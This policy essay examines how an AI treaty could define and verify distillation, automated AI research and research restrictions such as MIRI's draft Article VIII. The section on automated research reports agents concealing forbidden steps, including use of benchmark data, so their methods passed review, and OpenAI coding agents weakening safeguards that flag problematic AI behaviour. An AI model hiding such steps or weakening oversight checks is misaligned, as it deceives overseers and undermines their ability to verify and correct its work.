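Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from records of the traffic, and that other firms saw some of the same activity. It says it found MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These are a competitor's accusations, and outsiders cannot examine the records. Anthropic also argues for export controls on chips, which it says distillation undermines. It calls distillation itself a widely used and legitimate technique, and notes that frontier laboratories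 routinely distill their own models.

In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he did not explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot did not answer a request for comment before publication. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on social media that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

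The release dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot pretrained K3 on Fable's output. They do not rule out a short stage of post-training on that output, or the use of earlier American models. A list of K3's training data sources would be much better evidence, but no agreement obliges Moonshot to provide one.

The Chinese government also cited the short interval. A Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that the accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026)). In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's original three. The agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel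 agencies warn* (2026)). The ministry called this groundless too, described distillation as a neutral technique that American firms also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

Neither government objects to distillation itself. Kratsios said in the same statement that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open AI development. The dispute is over who trained on whose output, and whether they had permission. A treaty could require every state to report who trained on whose output without deciding whether they had permission. The United States would then also have to declare any American companies that had trained on Chinese models.

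It is unclear how much the student models gained. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's account, yet its models are among the strongest in China. Distillation may therefore matter less than the accusations imply, or a small number of well-chosen answers may be enough. Declarations of how much teacher output each model was trained on would help researchers find out.

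### What the legal definitions cover

The main American bill on the subject is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. It would have officials identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and would authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April 2026, a week after two members introduced the bill (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The vote was 43 to 0 (The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

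As introduced, it defines such an attack as the "unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" to copy, train or improve another model, which excludes training that the teacher's owner permits. The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms of service that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

Under the bill, whether distillation counts as an attack therefore depends in most cases on whether the model's owner permitted it. If two companies train identical student models on the same billion tokens, only the one without the owner's consent has carried out an attack. The owner could also turn a permitted project into an attack by changing its terms of service. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) criticised the bill in July for relying so heavily on terms of service and urged Congress to narrow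 the definition before going further.

A second bipartisan bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

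New York came closest to the definition a treaty needs. The original version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, defined "knowledge distillation" as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". It did not distinguish between permitted and unpermitted distillation. A model made this way from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*).

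On 27 March 2026 the governor signed an amended act that drops the clause and defines a frontier model only by its training compute, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Under the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds that threshold.

Treaty drafters could reuse the idea of the New York clause, but Kimi K3 illustrates several problems with its wording. Moonshot says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A regulator would have to know whether Fable is larger, but developers often keep parameter counts secret. Moonshot also says that K3's overall performance trails Fable's, so the company could dispute that the two have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and nobody could settle that dispute until the student model was finished.

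The $5 million minimum is also high. At $2 an hour, it buys 2.5 million H100 hours, enough for about 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at half the chips' peak speed. The 8-billion-parameter student described above would have cost much less, even including its pretraining.

The clause treated a distilled model as a frontier model in its own right, so it also covered any model distilled from that one. This rule is worth keeping because, without it, a developer could train a medium-sized model on a frontier teacher, use that model to teach a third, and have no duty to declare the third.

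American legislators have good reasons to define access instead of distillation itself. Sokhansanj argues that distillation fits existing ideas of theft badly because copyright does not protect purely AI-generated text, and a model's ordinary answers are hardly trade secrets if any customer can get them. He recommends acting against fraudulent access and leaving the technique alone. That is sensible advice for a sanctions law, since sanctions need a wrongdoer. But in a declaration treaty, a definition based on fraudulent access would leave out every company that distills its own models, however capable the results.

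### Four cases

The simplest definition of the technique might read:

> A state shall declare any training of a general-purpose model on more than 1 billion tokens of output from another model whose training used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

This wording covers both forms of distillation if each token counts once, whether the student learns from the teacher's text or from its probabilities. The words "general-purpose" exclude narrow tools, such as an email filter trained on labels from a large model. Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, but its figures show roughly what the threshold would catch. MiniMax's exchanges would pass a billion tokens if they averaged 77 tokens each, and Moonshot's if they averaged about 290. DeepSeek's would have to average nearly 6,700, which is possible for long reasoning but not for short answers.

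The treaty definition gives quite different results from the two American ones:

| Case | Treaty definition | H.R. 8283 as introduced | New York's original clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory compresses its own model | Covered | Not covered, because the owner consents | Covered if the compute cost exceeds $5 million |
| An academic uses an open-weight teacher | Covered above 1 billion tokens | Not covered, because the teacher is not closed | Not covered, because universities are exempt |
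| A company buys synthetic data | Covered, if the company knows which model wrote it | Unclear, because the buyer queried nothing | Covered if the student is smaller, similar in ability and above the cost limit |
| A developer collects web text that includes AI writing | Covered, read literally | Not covered | Unclear, because the clause has no minimum volume |

The most common large-scale use of distillation is probably a laboratory compressing its own model, which raises no question of theft. It still belongs in a declaration, because the small model may perform far better than its own training compute suggests. In reinforcement learning, a model often trains on answers written by a slightly earlier version of itself, and a strict reader could call that version "another model". Drafters should therefore exclude earlier versions from the same training run from the definition of distillation,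 since the treaty's definition of reinforcement learning already covers them.

Suppose a university group uses DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, as a teacher and has it write 500,000 worked solutions of 4,000 tokens each. The total is 2 billion tokens, twice the threshold. Generating them takes about 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or about 415 hours on an H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, that costs $830, so a student with a modest grant could have to file a declaration. A threshold of 10 billion tokens would exempt this project and most like it. But DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would then have to average 67,000 tokens to reach the threshold, and Moonshot's about 2,900.

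A developer that trains on synthetic data bought from a third party has to declare the work, even if another company queried the teacher model, because the treaty definition is about training. This is an advantage over H.R. 8283, whose conditions all concern querying. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes purchases of other people's conversations with models as harder to stop than direct attacks. However, the buyer may not know which model generated the data. A treaty could require developers to ask, and to refuse or declare as "unknown" any large data set whose supplier would not answer. It should also count model-generated text that people have edited, or a vendor could have staff change a few words and sell the result as human writing.

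The definition fails badly for web text, which is already full of AI writing. A developer that pretrains on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold if one token in 15,000 came from a large model. If 1% of the text did, that would be 150 billion tokens. Nearly every developer of a large model would have to declare distillation, including those that had tried to avoid AI-written text, and none could identify the teacher models. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data from its compute totals for much the same reason.

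A blanket exemption for public text would exempt too much, however, because people also publish collections of a single model's answers specifically for training. A developer that downloads such a collection knows that a model wrote the answers. The treaty could exempt text from a general crawl of the web and cover any data set whose publisher identifies it as a model's output.

### Can records show where the data came from?

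A provenance record for a data set would list its supplier, the model that generated it and the number of tokens the developer trained on. If the teacher model is commercial, inspectors could compare this record with the logs of the company that runs the model. For example, if a developer declared 2 billion tokens from Claude and Anthropic's logs showed 20 billion going to that developer, inspectors could ask about the discrepancy. They would need only the totals, so they would not have to read customers' conversations.

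The developer might have a good explanation, since its programmers could have used the other 18 billion tokens to write software. H.R. 8283 lets officials infer the purpose of queries from their volume and pattern, their concentration on particular abilities, and whether their timing matches the development of another model. Inspectors could use the same signs to decide which discrepancies to pursue. But the comparison works only if the provider knows who its customers are, and Anthropic says the fraudulent accounts concealed this.

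Open-weight teachers leave no such logs, because developers can run them on their own machines. Inspectors would have to examine the student's training run instead. They could repeat a short part of it with the declared data and check whether they got the same parameters. If the developer had used a data set in that part without declaring it, the results would differ. The developer would have to save copies of the model during training and let inspectors use them. The comparison would also have to allow for small differences between chips.

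Even a perfect match would show only which text the developer used, not who wrote it. A laboratory could label a teacher model's answers as its staff's work, and repeating the training run would give the same result. Inspectors could ask for records of payments to those staff, since paying people to write a billion tokens would be expensive. At about three-quarters of a word per token, a person writing 5,000 words a day would need about 150,000 working days to write that much. This check is quite strong for a large data set, but weaker if the laboratory also employs thousands of people to write and edit training data.

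Provenance records would therefore make honest declarations easy to check and would expose many careless omissions. They would be much less useful against a developer that falsifies its records and uses an open-weight teacher.

### Would routine use swamp the register?

Distillation is common enough for this to be a serious risk. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had at least partly distilled OpenAI's models, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that American officials treat small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development. Both governments have already said that the practice is widespread, and inspectors would learn little more than that if every such project needed its own entry.

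Annual lists would reduce the number of entries. A laboratory that made forty small models from three teachers would file one list, with the volume of output from each teacher. Drafters could also set a higher threshold for organisations that use little compute. A revised definition might read:

> (1) Each year, an organisation shall list every general-purpose model that it trained on more than 10 billion tokens of output from listed teachers. The threshold is 1 billion tokens for an organisation that must declare its annual compute.
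> (2) A listed teacher is any model that a state has declared because of its training compute or under this rule. The treaty's agency shall publish the names of all listed teachers.
> (3) Output includes purchased data, data sets that their publishers identify as a model's work, and text that people or software have edited. It excludes text from general web crawls and output from earlier versions of the student in the same training run.
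> (4) The organisation shall name the teachers, give the approximate volume of output from each, and keep records of where the data came from.

Users of a model often cannot find out how much compute went into it, so the published list would let a university group look up the model's name instead of estimating FLOP. In mid-2025 the list would have started with at most about 100 models, though adding distilled models would make it grow faster. The higher threshold would exempt most academic work. It would also exempt a start-up that made a very capable model from 9 billion well-chosen tokens, and no volume threshold can prevent that.

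Companies that trained on a teacher model without its owner's permission would have a strong reason not to report it, because an honest entry would be written evidence that they had broken the owner's terms of service. The owner could then sue or ask its government for sanctions. The form should therefore not ask about permission, and the agency should keep each entry from the teacher's owner. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably resent a rule that let inspectors, but not them, know who had distilled their models. But if the agency shared the entries with owners, the governments whose companies now face accusations would have little reason to submit complete ones.

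## AI systems that carry out AI research

AI agents, models that can write code, run it and act on the results over many steps, now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. A treaty could create a separate category for research in which agents propose, code, run and judge experiments meant to improve AI. The definition would depend on whether agents do the research, so the subject could be anything from optimizers to distillation.

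### How much of the work agents do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, though agent running time is not equivalent to human working time. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

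A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at how agents' performance varied from task to task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
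| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | Not given | 25% (August to October) |

These figures show how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers chose to give them, not what share of OpenAI's research agents do. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. Such a change could have a large effect. At the rates above, agents given 80 monitoring tasks and 20 serving tasks would finish about 68 of the 100, while the same agents given 20 monitoring tasks and 80 serving tasks would finish about 36.

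### An experiment with the whole loop

Anthropic researchers have tested agents that do nearly everything themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built from the model Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten faults in small open models. One of the faults was sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

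1. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, then picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, which it cannot change after seeing the result.
3. A separate model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

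The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each fault. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after a test, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores. People had also chosen benchmarks that could score each fault automatically, and much research has no such score.

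In a further test, an agent built from Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored close to the released version on the same ten faults. This is a narrow measure of alignment, but the agent was working on a frontier model.

The main experiments used very little compute. For one fault, 150 half-hour runs take 75 chip-hours, or under five hours on sixteen chips. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so at half its peak speed the training for all ten faults comes to about 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The proposed definition of large-scale experiments would require a laboratory to list a set of runs only if they used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, or at most $960 for five agents over 48 hours.

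All of this was safety research. If someone replaced the sycophancy benchmarks with programming tests, the same software would search for ways to make models better at programming, though it might find fewer. An exemption for safety research would therefore be easy to abuse, as it would be for other post-training.

### What to measure

People who want to limit or report this work often call it recursive self-improvement, but they define the term differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that autonomously designs and develops its successor. OpenAI's agents would not meet that definition while people set the priorities and choose which results to pursue, so a treaty that used it would give states nothing to declare until very late. EconoTimes defines the term more broadly, as "a process in which AI helps speed development of later AI systems". Any laboratory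 whose programmers use a coding assistant arguably meets this definition, so a treaty that used it would require states to declare almost everything.

The proposals mostly concern pace or disclosure. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In June Anthropic asked for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR summarises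 the statement in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Scher's catalogue of verification methods goes furthest, since it includes preventing the development of any AI system capable of AI research.

Carrying out these proposals would require a measure of automation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how they allocate their compute. Anthropic's figure for the first was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Three months earlier, the company had said that Claude wrote 80% of its code. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A treaty that applied once AI did half of a company's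 research would cover Anthropic if it counted code written, but not if it counted work led.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes what work a company does. This problem applies to any measure of AI's share of the work. If agents ran ten thousand small experiments that no manager would have paid a person to run, AI's share of the experiments would jump, even if the staff did exactly what they did before and learned little from the extra results.

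Outside evaluators have found these questions hard to settle even with good access. Anthropic's risk assessment uses an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the company's case using extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors.

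Surveying staff is no easier. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. OpenAI's November report also includes a survey, in which the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep the agents, but the question was hypothetical.

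These measures are therefore poor triggers for a duty to declare, but they would still be useful inside a declaration. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the current evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A treaty could require every large laboratory to report the same few figures each year, so that inspectors could follow the trend without deciding what number counts as automation.

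### Three boundaries and three cases

Drafters could define automated research by the agents' autonomy, by AI's share of research tasks, or by the compute that agents use. The results differ a good deal:

| Case | Software chooses the next experiment | AI does over half of research tasks | Agents use over 100,000 H100-equivalent hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer with a coding assistant | Not covered | Depends on what counts as a task | Not covered |
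| Automated hyperparameter search | Covered | Arguably covered | Not covered, since it uses no agents |
| Laboratory running thousands of agents | Covered, unless human approval exempts it | Depends on what counts as a task | Covered, if the agents run most of the time |

Hyperparameter search means trying many training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters, to find the best. A simple program can pick some settings, train a model and use the score to pick the next settings. Engineers have used such programs for years. They can run for a week unsupervised, so a definition of autonomous research that only required working without supervision would cover them. Drafters can exclude them by requiring that a general-purpose model design or choose the experiments.

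Human approval is harder to account for in a definition. According to OpenAI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months to July involved at least one human intervention. If any intervention made research non-autonomous, a company could avoid declaring its work by having an employee approve proposals with little review. A safer definition would cover the research loop whether or not a person approves each step.

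Compute is the easiest of the three to measure. Suppose 1,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, using a model with 100 billion active parameters:

1,000 × 50 × 2 × 100 billion = 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second

That would occupy about 100 H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed, or 876,000 chip-hours in a year. Real agents also read a lot of text, which adds to the figure, and they sit idle while experiments run. Price would be a worse unit. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose 62% in one month to $2,400, and OpenAI says a shift to more expensive models may partly explain the rise.

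But the amount of compute agents use doesn't show what they are doing. The same agents could compare training methods or write payroll software. A usable definition needs to identify the activity by the research loop and use a compute threshold to exclude small projects.

### From projects to a standing programme

A declaration entry for nuclear research gives a project's location and aim, and the government updates it once a year. AI agents can finish a project before anyone has declared it. A laboratory running a hundred searches like those of Chen and colleagues at the same time would test about 15,000 methods in two days. Listing each method would give inspectors more entries than they could review, and the laboratory would have abandoned nearly all of the methods by the next annual update.

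Agents also make the definitions of other kinds of research harder to apply. The proposed rule for large-scale experiments adds together runs whose results a developer compares. When five agents share a leaderboard, the rule sensibly joins their 150 runs into one set. But if every agent in the company reads the same leaderboard, all the company's experiments become one set, and inspectors learn almost nothing from the entry. Distillation may also become harder to track, because an agent that writes training examples for another model is acting as its teacher. Chen and colleagues banned this so that any gain would come from the method, but a commercial laboratory would not have that reason to avoid it.

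A requirement to list the methods that a developer has adopted for a declared training run would be more workable, because only a limited number of methods go into the final model, however many the AI agents test.

For the rest, a state could declare a standing programme. This has a precedent, since the IAEA accepts a description of a programme as well as of a single project. A definition might read:

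> (1) An organisation shall declare its automated research, meaning all work in which general-purpose models, or agents built from them, design or choose experiments that train, alter or compare general-purpose models, and use the results to choose further experiments. This includes work in which people approve each experiment.
> (2) The duty applies if the agents and their experiments together use more than 100,000 H100-equivalent hours in any twelve consecutive months, including work by affiliates and paid contractors.
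> (3) The declaration shall give the aims of the work, the sites, the models behind the agents, the largest number of agents running at once, the compute used for each kind of experiment, and the people who can stop the work. The organisation shall report any major change within thirty days.
> (4) The organisation shall record every experiment in a log that the agents cannot alter, and shall open the log to inspectors. Work that also meets another definition in the treaty needs a separate declaration.

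A university group with one eight-chip machine would stay below the threshold even if it ran the machine all year, using about 70,000 chip-hours. A programmer whose assistant repairs a piece of code would be exempt, as would an agent that only watches a training run for faults. Some debugging would be hard to classify, because an agent may train a model briefly to check whether a repair worked. At a large laboratory, how this debugging is classified would change only the reported total. An organisation could not get under the threshold by splitting its work into fifty programmes, because it has to count them together.

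The definition covers agents built from any general-purpose model because researchers can move their work to another model if a rule covers only one. In August OpenAI introduced security controls that restricted where staff could run its Astra model. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% over the following week, but a rise in work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A declaration rule would disrupt research far less than those controls did, but a company could switch models in the same way to avoid declaring.

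The log has to be independent of the agents because they sometimes misreport what they have done. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. In some of these, the agent had concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, so that its method would pass review. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A company that based its declaration on its agents' summaries could therefore file a false declaration without any employee lying.

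Good logs would give inspectors a full record of what an AI system tried and in what order, which they rarely get from human researchers. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and normative objections than closely monitoring people. Inspectors could not read millions of entries, but they could draw a random sample. If 1% of a programme's experiments concerned a subject missing from its declaration, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If the share were one in 10,000, the chance would be only 3%, so a laboratory could still hide a small project among its other experiments.

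There would be no log to sample outside the declared laboratories. Scher points out that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially when the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware. A start-up could repeat one of Anthropic's 48-hour searches for little more than $1,000 and would have no duty to report it.

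## A draft treaty that defines research by its expected results

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California published a draft treaty that restricts research largely according to what its results would do. They want governments to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI) until someone can develop it safely, and they define ASI as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. The draft limits training runs by compute and restricts research separately, in Article VIII.

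### What Article VIII covers

The article restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification of the treaty. It lists four groups:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed
- distributed or decentralised training methods that would let someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds
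- advances in making AI chips and their components
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

A government applying the first group has to predict what a method will do for models that may not exist yet. American gain-of-function policy also relies on predicted results, but a biologist can test an altered bacterium by infecting mice and seeing whether they die sooner. Nobody has built an ASI, so no experiment can show how much closer a method brings developers to one.

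Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks, is exempt if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

An earlier version, *Article VIII*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. It has no exemption for applications. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or AI more efficient, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, calls its text illustrative and admits that its writers are not well versed in international law.

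The November draft is narrower, but in their notes on it, Scher and colleagues extend the ban to anything that could raise capabilities or reduce the compute that training needs. The notes also include methods that improve a finished model's answers without retraining it, whereas the first group in the article mentions only training. A government that relied on the notes would restrict much more research than one that relied on the article.

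### Controlled research, banned research and who decides

A Research Controls division, part of the treaty's technical body, would classify all restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They would prohibit banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it, or help anyone else do it. The article doesn't assign any of the four groups to a class, so a laboratory that knew its work was restricted would still have to ask whether it could continue.

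Every member state would have a representative in the division, which would answer questions from researchers and governments about where the boundaries lie. The division could also change the boundaries and the definition of restricted research. Any member of the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto a change. The emergency power to change compute thresholds for thirty days would also apply to these boundaries.

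This is a much greater power than the IAEA has over its guidelines on nuclear research. The IAEA can explain how to apply a list of seven items but cannot add to it. Under Article VIII, an unrestricted project could become restricted partway through, without any government signing a new text.

### A better optimizer from a university

Suppose a university group develops an optimizer that trains a 1-billion-parameter language model with 25% less compute. The group uses sixteen H100s, which MIRI describes as about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster.

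A language model is a general-purpose system, so the case depends on whether a 25% saving would "dramatically" reduce the compute required. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the optimizer's saving equals about three months of ordinary progress. Their example of unusually fast progress is the Transformer, which they credit with a 7.2-fold reduction. A ministry would probably conclude that the optimizer is not covered, but it would have no numerical threshold to cite.

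Four improvements of this size, used together, could cut compute by more than a factor of three, which is more than a year's progress. None of the four would be dramatic on its own, so the group behind each one could honestly leave it unreported.

If the optimizer had unexpectedly cut compute by a factor of five, the research would probably have become restricted on the day the results came in. Another article sensibly requires each country to set up secure channels for reporting such "inadvertent discoveries", but the researchers would already know the method by the time they reported it.

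### A drug-discovery method that transfers

A pharmaceutical company trains a model to predict which molecules will bind to a protein. It has few examples, so its engineers, who have no interest in language, invent a training method that learns more from each one. A year later, another team applies the method to a language model and finds that the model needs only a fifth of the usual text.

The article lists drug discovery as a permitted application, but a company loses the exemption if its method advances general capabilities, whatever the company intended. Training a model of the same size on a fifth of the text takes a fifth of the compute. That saving equals about eighteen months of ordinary progress and could well count as dramatic.

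The draft does not settle when the company's work became restricted. Treating it as restricted from the start, because it always had this effect even though nobody had noticed, would be unfair to the engineers and useless to inspectors. It would be better to follow the nuclear rule, under which a laser method for separating stable isotopes becomes declarable when somebody tries to adapt it to uranium. The second team would then have to report its work, and the company would have to report only if it continued developing the method for general-purpose models.

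### A more efficient chip

A start-up designs a hearing-aid chip that recognises speech using 20% less electricity than competing chips. The chip fits the draft's definition of AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI computations. The fourth group covers the design of "more efficient AI chips" and sets no minimum improvement, so the start-up's work appears to be restricted.

But the article's opening limits it to research that would materially advance towards ASI or undermine verification, and a hearing-aid chip does neither. The draft doesn't specify whether research on the list must also pass this opening test. If it must, the start-up is free to continue; otherwise, it needs the division's permission. The earlier version was clearer because it restricted research that met any listed condition.

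A 20% cut in a data-centre chip's power use is more relevant to the treaty. Ten thousand H100s use about 7 megawatts, and the more efficient chips would use 5.6 for the same work. Scher and colleagues want to restrict such designs partly because a data centre that uses less power is easier to hide.

| Project | Words that decide the case | November 2025 draft | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
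| University optimizer | "dramatically reduce" | Probably unrestricted | Restricted, because any gain in efficiency counts |
| Drug-discovery method | "does not advance general cognitive capabilities" | Probably restricted once it is known to transfer, and perhaps before | No exemption, but unclear until someone uses it in a frontier model |
| Hearing-aid chip | "more efficient AI chips" | Unclear, because of the opening test | Restricted |

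The chip wording is the easiest to apply because engineers can measure how much electricity an operation uses. It also affects ordinary industry the most. Scher and colleagues estimate that the most relevant hardware companies have about a million employees, compared with about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies.

### Why the authors want wording they can revise

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary because, as methods improved, each year inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's to keep the same control over capabilities. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers, but Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong.

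They worry more about sudden advances than steady progress, which would at least give governments time to see that the treaty was weakening. Another invention like the Transformer might come with little warning. An entirely different approach might also need far less compute than current methods, and a list of those methods would not include it. The earlier version gives AlphaGo, the Go-playing system of 2016, as an example of an advanced AI that does not fit neatly into today's stages of training, so a list written around those stages might have missed it.

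These are good reasons to let an expert body update the rules, but weaker reasons to leave the initial boundary vague, because the division could start with a precise list and add to it. The nuclear definition also allows for new methods by naming measurable results, but nobody can measure progress "toward superintelligent performance" in the same way.

### Vagueness and ordinary science

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to definitions of this kind, though it was written about proposals to ban anything that might lead to human extinction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The author argues that such a law has to apply before the harm occurs, so it must prohibit specific precursors with clear thresholds, as nuclear treaties do. The author thinks courts can tolerate some ambiguity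 in ordinary crimes because a mistake there does not end civilisation.

The draft partly meets this objection, because it bans training above fixed amounts of compute whether or not a disaster has occurred. Article VIII is more vulnerable, because a prosecutor would have to show that a method "would" advance towards ASI, and the defence could find experts who disagreed. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), the draft's lead author, acknowledged the related problem that it is difficult to distinguish benign from dangerous AI.

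Ordinary science would suffer most from the uncertainty around the exemption for applications. A biologist studying proteins can't promise that her training method will never help a language model, so her university's lawyers might tell her to ask the division before publishing anything new. Safety researchers would face a similar problem, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The draft lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the limits on training compute, but Article VIII has no exemption for safety research.

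### Constitutional limits in the United States

A treaty that restricted research would need domestic laws to enforce it, and American courts could strike those laws down. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines this problem. Alex Mark did most of the work under Scher's supervision, and MIRI describes the analysis as a starting point for future research.

The First Amendment can protect computer code as speech. In 1999 an appeals court protected an encryption program called Snuffle, which its author had used to communicate ideas. Mark thinks training algorithms would probably receive similar protection because engineers write, read and discuss them. A model's parameters probably would not, since they are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to exchange ideas.

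A law that classified AI research as secret could lead to a prior restraint, a government order that stops people from publishing. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark doubts that predictions about superintelligence would meet that standard without hard evidence.

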